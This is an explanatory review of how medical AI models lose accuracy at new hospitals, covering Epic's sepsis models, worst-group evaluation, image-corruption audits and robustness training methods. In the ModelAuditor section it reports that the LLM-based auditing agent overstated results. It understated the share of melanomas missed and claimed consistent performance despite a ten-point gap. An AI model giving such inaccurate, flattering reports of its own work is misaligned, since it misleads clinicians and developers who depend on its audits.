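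A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external performance in 77 studies. The average drop was 6%, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The average is even less informative in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a meta-analysis of models that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease. Pooled sensitivity was almost the same in studies with only internal validation (0.92) and those with external validation (0.90). But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.32 to 0.99. That interval matters more than the average to a hospital considering buying such a model.

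### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software, sells a model that warns of it. The first version was a regression model that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

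Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and at an alert threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases in which an alert could have made the most difference.

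Distribution shift explains only part of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

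Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before use. Raising the threshold would not fix the model's performance, because the model would produce fewer false alarms but miss even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is harder to dismiss, because the study did not test a tuned version.

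Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the result depends heavily on which scores researchers count. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university and took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
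| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital and the software are the same in every row. The model ranked patients no better than chance before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a blood culture. A score that rises after such an order mostly reflects what the doctor already suspects. Some of the drop in performance may occur because less information is available early in a stay.

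Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

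| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUCs match or exceed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 at three of the four sites, and come close at Michigan. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second was better at every site. The thresholds are more worrying, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUC would not have shown this. The results also leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, which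 the model needs to give reliable scores.

The alert burden remains heavy. Based on the 2026 team's analysis of every score rather than one per patient, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Clinicians could also see the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself could make the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

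All four systems had retrained the model, so the study did not measure how well the standard version performs at new hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. In the hourly assessment, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The single-score method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them.

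Measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is as large as many of the gaps between hospitals in the radiology review. Before attributing a gap to a new hospital, evaluators need to check that both figures use the same definition, time cut-off and unit of analysis.

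Vendor figures are not always too high. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external validations of several Epic models. The first sepsis model averaged 0.65, well below the company's range, but a model that predicts general deterioration averaged 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested first-generation models.

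### Worst-group performance

An average can conceal a hospital or a group of patients for whom the model barely works. If M_g is the performance in group g, worst-group performance is

M_worst = min_g M_g

For a measure of error, the worst result is the highest value instead of the lowest. Patel and colleagues list results from one study of the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so at the worst hospital the model did only slightly better than chance. That hospital contributed more than 200,000 encounters, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for its low score. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems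 in very sick patients.

A model's performance can also differ between groups of patients within a hospital. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, Dutta and colleagues found AUCs of 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those who were admitted. Much of the overall score therefore comes from separating patients well enough to go home from those who needed to stay, which doctors can do without the model. The pneumonia networks similarly benefited on pooled data from telling two hospitals apart.

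TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes an evaluation of a separate Epic model for children at eight emergency departments in New York. The model identified 36% of sepsis cases overall but only 22% among Black children. The evaluation included only 189 cases in total, so the 22% figure is based on a small number of children.

When groups are small, the lowest group score can reflect chance as well as poor performance. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in each of ten groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The lowest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, even though the model performs equally well in every group. Researchers should report a confidence interval for each group and choose the groups before looking at the results.

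They may also fail to think of the group that matters. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, offer a way to search for it in an ordinary test set. The user first decides which variables may change, W, and which must keep their distribution, Z. For example, W could be the time of day when staff order blood tests, and Z the patient's age. A second model then estimates μ(w, z), the average error for patients with each combination of values. For each value of Z, the method keeps only the share α of patients with the highest expected error, and averages over them:

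R_α = E_Z [ mean of μ(W, Z) over the worst share α, given Z ]

Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of patients who have daytime tests and 20% of those who have night tests, whatever their age, and that 10% of patients have night tests. The overall error is 6.5%. With α set to 25%, the worst group consists of all the night patients and enough daytime patients to make up 25% of the total. Its error is (10 × 20% + 15 × 5%) / 25 = 11%. This is the error to expect at a hospital where 40% of patients have night tests.

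A developer can run this search without data from another hospital, and can vary one clinical practice while keeping the patient population fixed. But the result depends on α, and choosing α requires judging how different another hospital could plausibly be. μ is also hard to estimate with many variables, so the researchers derived a correction that reduces the bias from errors in the second model. The main limitation is that the search only reweights patients already in the test set, so it cannot show how the model will perform with a scanner or diagnosis code that none of them had.

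### Simulated image corruption and ModelAuditor

Developers can imitate some unseen conditions by altering test images, with changes such as blur, noise or different brightness. They apply each change at several strengths and record how far performance falls. MedMNIST-C, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig introduced in 2024, provides corrupted versions of 12 medical image datasets, with corruptions suited to each type of imaging. Research teams can use it to compare networks or training methods, including adversarial training, because everyone applies the same corruptions. Language models need other alterations, such as reworded questions.

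Tests that artificially distort images are easy to run and isolate the cause of a failure. If performance falls when only the brightness has changed, brightness is responsible. But a model that passes may still fail at a real hospital, where prevalence, patients and labelling can change along with the images. The tests can also miss a model's reliance on shortcuts. A pneumonia network that relies on recognising the hospital may still recognise it in a slightly blurred image, and the link between hospital and disease remains intact throughout the test set. Its score can then stay high until it is used at a hospital where that link is absent. Conversely, a model may fail on distortions that no clinic would produce and still work well in practice.

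Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, tried to choose corruptions more realistically. Their program, ModelAuditor, uses a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to plan the test. The user supplies an image classifier and some familiar images, and answers questions about the clinic, its equipment and the relative seriousness of different errors. Two instances of the language model then debate which performance measures to use, following instructions drawn from Metrics Reloaded, a guideline for evaluating image analysis. They also debate which corruptions to apply from a catalogue of 22, and how strong to make each one. In one debate about skin images, an instance argued for small changes in hue because large ones are less common in clinics.

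The program applies the chosen corruptions to a sample of the images, and the language model writes a report with suggestions for retraining. An audit takes five to ten minutes and costs about 50 cents. Kuhn and Buettner report that the chosen measures always matched the guideline's checklist. Since the instructions came from the same guideline, the match mainly shows that the language model followed them.

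Written audit reports need checking against the measured results. In an audit of a leading melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The report said the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half.

To test ModelAuditor's recommendations, Kuhn and Buettner retrained four networks that detect cancer in Camelyon17 images, adding the recommended image alterations to the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its last column divides the improvement at the held-out hospital by the original gap.

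| Network | In-distribution, original | Held-out hospital, original | Held-out hospital, retrained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 94.9% | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 29% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 88.4% | 60% |

Kuhn and Buettner say that the advice recovered 15–25% of lost performance, which is less than their detailed results imply. They may have meant percentage points in some cases, because the largest improvement here is 14.7 points.

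A generic set of image alterations called AutoAugment achieved much of the recovery without an audit, closing between 28% and 52% of the same gaps. The original networks were a weak starting point because they had trained without any image alterations. On chest X-rays from another source, ModelAuditor's advantage over AutoAugment was less than 0.01 in AUC. The advantage was clearer on skin images from an Australian clinic, where AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three of the four networks and ModelAuditor's advice raised all four, though one only barely.

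Kuhn and Buettner also gave the retrained vision transformer to an instance of ModelAuditor that had no record of the first audit. It reported that the network could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network's balanced accuracy at the held-out hospital was still almost ten points below its in-distribution score.

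## Training methods meant to make models more stable

Developers can try to make an unstable model more stable by changing the training data, the training objective, or the model they start from. Each method relies on an assumption about how a new hospital will differ from those in the training data, and tends to work only as far as that assumption holds.

### Pooling data from several hospitals

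Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce a loss, which is a score that rises as predictions get worse. Let R_e(θ) be the average loss on patients from hospital e, and π_e that hospital's share of the training data. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the patients and minimises their average loss:

min_θ Σ_e π_e · R_e(θ)

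Empirical risk minimization (ERM) assumes that future patients will resemble those in the pooled training data. Adding hospitals makes this more likely because the data then cover more kinds of patients and equipment.

Sabovčik, Ntalianis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving predictive performance in incident heart failure using machine learning*, measured the benefit of training on several cohorts. They used six research cohorts with 30,354 people, of whom 1,068 developed heart failure. They held out each cohort in turn and predicted its cases with models trained on one other cohort or on all five others. The five-cohort models did consistently better. On one cohort, the more flexible model type reached a c-index (a version of the AUC for events over time) of 0.812 with five training cohorts and 0.714 with one. Five cohorts also contain more people than one, so some of the gain may come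 from the amount of data rather than its variety.

Pooling data from different hospitals can also create a shortcut, as it did in the experiments by Zech and colleagues. Using the link between hospital and pneumonia lowered the network's average loss, which is what empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises.

### Augmentation, noise and harmonisation

Data augmentation alters the training images at random while keeping their labels. If T is a random alteration, such as a change of brightness, training minimises the average of

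loss(f_θ(T(x)), y)

with a new T each time an image comes up. (Adversarial training instead picks the small alteration that increases the loss most.) The method assumes that the alterations resemble real differences between hospitals and leave the diagnosis unchanged. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network that has seen the same lesion in many colours cannot rely on colour, which helps if colour reflects the camera and hurts if it reflects the disease.

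In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) tried a simple form of augmentation on a very small dataset. They trained a model to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia using 509 chest X-rays from a single Spanish imaging network. Software first cropped each image to the lungs. They started with a model pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its final part, adding four kinds of random noise that can arise when equipment captures, transmits or stores an image. They then tested the model on 97 images from the Spanish sources and 849 from collections in the United States and Germany. The table gives averages over 31 random seeds.

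| Measure | Spanish images, no noise | Spanish images, noise | External images, no noise | External images, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Sensitivity | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.775 |
| Specificity | 0.778 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

Training with noise raised the external AUC by 0.052 and lowered the internal AUC by 0.028. The size of the gap between them fell from 0.060 to 0.021. The specificity gap widened from 0.046 to 0.112 because specificity fell on the Spanish images, while external specificity rose slightly. The networks trained with noise also differed more from seed to seed. The standard deviation of their external AUC was 0.033, compared with 0.018 without noise.

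Mai and Hall also ran three experiments in which the COVID-19 and pneumonia images came from unrelated institutions, such as a German collection and the NIH. Noise still helped, but a large gap remained. One would expect this if the networks were using shortcuts like those DeGrave and colleagues found, because noise hides only some of the differences between sources.

Harmonisation tries to remove the differences between sources before the model sees the data. In pathology, stain normalisation recolours slides towards a common standard. For a measurement taken from scans, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, a simple version rescales the values from each scanner s:

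x′ = μ + σ · (x − μ_s) / σ_s

Here μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation on that scanner, and μ and σ are those for all scanners combined. The rescaling assumes that scanners' averages differ because of the equipment. If one clinic's patients have a thinner cortex because more of them have dementia, the rescaling removes part of the disease's effect along with the scanner's. More careful versions therefore adjust for known differences between patients. The developer also needs some scans from the new machine to estimate μ_s and σ_s.

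These methods are most convincing when developers know what varies in the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, report that differences in staining account for most of the variation between hospitals in the Camelyon17 lymph node images, and that earlier researchers closed the performance gap on a similar dataset with augmentation designed for stains. Koh and colleagues caution that patients and cancer subtypes can also differ between hospitals, and recolouring does not address those differences.

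### Group distributionally robust optimisation

ERM can neglect a small hospital because its patients contribute little to the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss in the worst group instead:

min_θ max_e R_e(θ)

Suppose that hospital A supplies 90% of the data and hospital B 10%, and that training has to choose between two models.

| | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Worst loss |
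|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.155 | 0.20 |

ERM selects Model 1 because its average loss is lower, and GroupDRO selects Model 2 because its worst loss is lower. The better choice depends on the share of future patients who resemble those at B. If that share is q, the average loss is 0.10 + 0.30q for Model 1 and 0.15 + 0.05q for Model 2, so Model 2 is better when q is above 0.2.

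At each training step, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups with the largest current errors. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) assumes that future data are a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The average loss on any such mixture is at most the loss in the worst group, so lowering the worst group's loss protects against every mixture. The method gives no guarantee for a hospital whose patients or scanners fall outside the training groups.

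The developer also has to choose the groups. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by both the label and the suspected shortcut. For the pneumonia detector, the groups would be patients with and without pneumonia at each hospital. Grouping by hospital alone might not help, because predicting from a hospital's high case rate lowers the loss within that hospital as well. With the finer grouping, the few pneumonia patients at the low-prevalence hospital form their own group, and a network that relies on the hospital does badly on them.

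GroupDRO can also fail when a large network memorises its training data, which is especially easy with a small hospital's patients. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the worst-case objective has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. After full training, ERM and GroupDRO both classified nearly all training images correctly but scored only 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. With early stopping, GroupDRO scored 88.3% on the worst group and ERM 25.0%. GroupDRO therefore needs early stopping or another strong restriction on memorising.

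### Invariance, feature alignment and anchor regression

Other methods try to find relations that hold at every hospital, in the hope that they will also hold at the next one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a network as two parts. The first, φ, turns an image into features, and the second, w, is a simple classifier that turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for features for which the same w is best at every hospital. The usual version minimises

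Σ_e [ R_e(w∘φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w∘φ)‖² ]

The gradient ∇_w is zero when no small change to w would lower the loss at hospital e. The penalty is therefore zero only when this holds at every hospital, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose a marker on the film accompanies pneumonia in 90% of cases at one hospital and 60% at another. The best weight for the marker then differs between the two hospitals, so the penalty is above zero for a network that uses the marker.

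IRM assumes that patients with the same features have the same chance of disease at every hospital, including the new one, and that the training hospitals differ enough to reveal the shortcuts. It would not penalise a shortcut based on a marker that was equally common among cases at all the training hospitals. The first assumption is doubtful in medicine because the risk associated with any finding changes with the prevalence of disease. IRM may therefore penalise genuine signs of disease when prevalence differs between hospitals.

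Feature alignment asks for something different, namely that the features themselves look alike everywhere. The best-known version, correlation alignment (CORAL), adds a penalty for each pair of hospitals a and b:

λ · ( ‖m_a − m_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖² )

where m is the average of the features at a hospital and C their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The penalty needs no diagnoses, so a developer can include unlabelled images from the new hospital. Related methods compare the whole distribution of features, or train a second network to recognise the hospital and change the features until it fails.

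Alignment makes sense if hospitals differ only in their equipment, but in Zech and colleagues' data they also differ in how common pneumonia is. A perfect pneumonia feature, equal to 1 in patients with the disease and 0 in everyone else, would average 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. CORAL would penalise that difference and push the network away from the feature it should learn.

Anchor regression is a milder method, designed for linear models that predict a number. It splits the squared error into two parts. If r_i is the error for patient i and r̄_e the average error at that patient's hospital, it minimises

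Σ_i (r_i − r̄_e)² + γ · Σ_i r̄_e²

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on errors that an entire hospital shares. Suppose one model has a within-hospital squared error of 9 per patient, but its predictions average one day too high at one hospital and one day too low at another. A second model has a within-hospital error of 10.5 and is right on average at both. With least squares, the first model has the lower total error, 10 against 10.5. With γ = 3, the first model's total rises to 12 and the second's stays at 10.5, so the second is chosen. The method assumes that the next hospital will differ from the training hospitals in the same ways they differ from each other, though perhaps by more, and γ sets how much more. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Londschien and colleagues in which anchor regression helped models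 transfer across nine intensive-care databases.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A developer can also start from a foundation model and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually still uses ERM, but it starts from parameters learned from a huge range of images. This approach assumes that pretraining covered images like those at the new hospital, and that fine-tuning does not undo what the model learned from them.

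In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption on MedSAM, a model trained on more than a million medical images to outline a lesion or organ inside a box that the user draws. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder turns the features and the box into an outline. They fine-tuned MedSAM in six ways on close-up images of skin lesions from a collection of 2,594 images. They then tested it on other images from that collection, 200 skin images from a different source, 647 breast ultrasound images and 362 mammograms.

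One of the six ways was full fine-tuning, which updates both the encoder and decoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original parameter matrix W₀ and adds a small correction, W = W₀ + BA, where B and A have few entries. Visual prompt tuning freezes the encoder, adds a few trainable inputs to it, and trains the decoder. The table gives the change from the original MedSAM in the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 to 1.

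| Method | Trained parameters | Same skin collection | Other skin source | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.4 million | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| LoRA, encoder only | 4.1 million | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 million | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| Decoder only | 4.1 million | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Prompt tuning, first layer | 4.1 million | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
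| Prompt tuning, all layers | 4.2 million | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |

All six methods made the model worse on ultrasound and mammograms. Full fine-tuning lost the least performance, even though it changed the most parameters. This may be partly because its learning rate was ten times smaller than that of the other methods, so each training step changed the parameters less. Losses were also smaller when the decoder's internal features stayed close to those of the original model, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but there was almost no such relation for the encoder.

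The averages cover tests with both accurate and deliberately misplaced boxes. Fine-tuning with randomly misplaced boxes gave every method its best results on skin images. On ultrasound and mammograms, every method did worse after this training than after fine-tuning with accurate boxes. Training the models to tolerate a careless user's boxes thus made them less stable under another kind of change.

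Clinics would not use a skin model to read mammograms, so the large losses matter mainly to developers who want one general model to keep working on several tasks. For a skin clinic that receives images from a new source, the results on the other skin source matter more, and LoRA produced the largest improvement on that source.

### How often the special methods beat ordinary training

Domain generalisation means training a model on several sources so that it works on one it has never seen. Researchers have produced dozens of methods for this, most of which beat ERM in the papers that introduced them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were unfair. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with no medical data, and gave ERM and eight other methods the same networks, augmentation and number of tuning attempts. They trained 45,900 networks in total. When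 they tuned every method on data from the training sources, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen sources, and two of the other methods did better, by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Under other tuning rules, no method beat ERM by as much as one point on average. On four standard datasets, their carefully tuned ERM also beat the best published result.

WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, repeated the test on ten datasets with more realistic shifts. In 28 comparisons of ERM with CORAL, IRM or GroupDRO, the alternative to ERM won four. Three of those wins came on a dataset of online comments in which every group in the test also appeared in training. GroupDRO assumes this situation, and it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The gains from CORAL and IRM there came from showing the network more examples from small groups.

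For Camelyon17, the medical dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues used images from the fourth hospital to choose settings and kept those from the fifth for the final test because they looked the most different. They trained each network from scratch ten times, without altering the images' colours.

| Method | Accuracy at training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
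| GroupDRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |

Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across the ten runs, so the difference between ERM and GroupDRO could easily be chance, but CORAL's 11-point deficit is too large to be. Adding training data from the fifth hospital helped far more than any of the methods. When the team moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

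Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested whether the methods could protect against changes over time. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, divided into four periods between 2008 and 2019, to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The AUC of a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data was 0.090 lower on 2017–2019 data. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant about one more missed case.

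The researchers then treated each period up to 2016 as a separate source and trained networks with GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL and two other alignment methods. On patients from 2017–2019, some did slightly better than ERM trained on the same years and others slightly worse. Giving the alignment methods unlabelled records from the final period made no meaningful difference. Training ERM on data up to 2016 instead of 2010 raised its AUC by up to 0.049, but it also made the training set about three times larger.

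Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed, though ERM remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding that ERM++, a more heavily tuned version of ERM, outperformed all recent special methods on DomainBed. However, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports clear improvements over ERM on retinal images for both IRM and V-REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between sources. The paper introduces an improved form of IRM, and DomainBed gives some reason for caution about such results, because ERM often does better when researchers tune it as carefully as the new method.

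Zhu and colleagues compared several methods for predicting death in intensive care. They trained on eICU, a database from many American hospitals, and tested on MIMIC-IV, the Boston data that Guo and colleagues used, and then did the reverse. Their own method, DISCERN, estimates how patient selection links background factors such as age to disease in a database, and removes that part of the evidence. The table gives the methods' AUCs. Early fusion combines the different kinds of data before the network processes them, late fusion combines them afterwards, and SWAD averages a network's parameters over a stretch of training.

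| Method | eICU to MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, early fusion | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| ERM, late fusion | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| GroupDRO | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| CORAL | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| V-REx | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| SWAD-style averaging | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| ERM with DISCERN's network | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |

GroupDRO, CORAL and V-REx again performed about as well as ERM or worse. DISCERN beat ERM with the same network by 0.036 and 0.035, but that network gave the weakest ERM model in both directions. DISCERN beat the better of the two simpler ERM models by 0.010 and 0.020. Zhu and colleagues call the results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test data during earlier development. An earlier variant of DISCERN did worse than ERM at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in older patients (AUC 0.711 vs. 0.738).

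The largest recent comparison has no medical data. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that special methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Their results look better for diagnosing motor faults, where seven of eight special methods beat ERM and the best raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%. But the rankings changed from task to task, so a hospital could not have chosen the right method from its record on other tasks. The only method that did worse than ERM on motors was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound.

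### Why model selection is the weak point

Nearly every method has settings that the developer must choose, such as the penalty strength λ or when to stop training. Choosing the settings that score best on held-out patients from the training hospitals can favor a less stable model, because a shortcut works on those patients too. Suppose that with λ at 0, 1 and 10 a network has an AUC of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86 on those patients, and 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84 at a new hospital. A developer who sees only the first three numbers would choose λ = 0, although the model with λ = 10 is the most stable.

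DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two possible labels. The digit's colour predicts the label, but the strength and direction of this link vary by source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by three rules. The first used held-out images from the training sources. The second left out one training source at a time and averaged the scores on the omitted sources. The third used images from the test source, which a developer would not normally have, and they limited it to 20 attempts.

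| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training source left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%. IRM could find a network that largely ignored colour, but neither of the first two rules selected it. The same thing may have happened in the medical comparisons. Guo and colleagues found that tuning tended to select penalties too weak to have much effect on training. Stronger penalties did not help in their case either, so poor selection cannot be the whole explanation.

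Several of the other experiments would also have misled a developer who looked only at familiar data. She would have rejected Mai and Hall's noise because it lowered the internal AUC. For MedSAM, she would have chosen LoRA, which lost more performance than the other methods on ultrasound and mammograms. On Camelyon17, she would have chosen CORAL, which had the highest accuracy at the training hospitals but the lowest at the fifth hospital.

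Using a separate hospital to choose the settings is a sensible remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as using familiar data. In DomainBed, leaving out one source at a time gave worse results on average, though most of ERM's decline came from Colored MNIST. A single extra hospital may also be too few, since CORAL and IRM both outperformed ERM at Camelyon17's fourth hospital but did worse than ERM at the fifth. Koh and colleagues also found that some of their networks did well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that they could not reliably identify these networks from the training and validation data.

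Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless its inventors provide a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule relies on an assumption about how the next hospital will differ, and a developer cannot test that assumption until she has data from that hospital.

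## Whether greater stability costs benchmark accuracy

Some changes to training improve a model's performance at new hospitals but lower its score on familiar data, as the noise Mai and Hall added did. Others improve both. Whether a developer must give up benchmark accuracy for stability depends on which features the model uses and which it could use instead.

### When a cost must arise

Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a model diagnoses it from two yes-or-no features. The first is a sign of the disease that is correct for 80% of patients at every hospital. The second is a marker on the image that is correct for 90% of patients at the training hospital but only 50% elsewhere, which is no better than chance. Errors in the two features are independent.

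The model only has to choose between the sign and the marker when they disagree. At the training hospital, the sign is right and the marker wrong for 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of patients, while the marker is right and the sign wrong for 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The most accurate rule there is therefore to follow the marker every time and ignore the sign.

| Rule | Accuracy at training hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
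|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 90% | 50% |
| Follow the sign | 80% | 80% |

A model can also follow the marker in a share p of the cases where the two features disagree. Its accuracy is then 80 + 10p percent at the training hospital and 80 − 30p percent elsewhere, so each point gained at the training hospital lowers accuracy elsewhere by three points. No rule that uses only these two features can avoid this trade-off. ERM sets p = 1 because it uses data only from the training hospital.

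The stable model loses accuracy at the training hospital because it has no stable feature as good as the marker. If sharper scans made the sign right for 92% of patients, following the sign would be the best rule there too, and the model would score 92% everywhere. Stability would then not reduce accuracy, but the marker could still do harm in a model that returns probabilities. For a patient with the sign but no marker, the correct risk is 56% at the training hospital and 92% elsewhere, so a model calibrated at the training hospital would badly underestimate the risk at the others.

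### Accuracy on the line

Real models use far more than two features, so only experiments can show which pattern is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each on held-out data from its training source and on data from a new source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On most datasets the points fell close to a straight line, and models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data.

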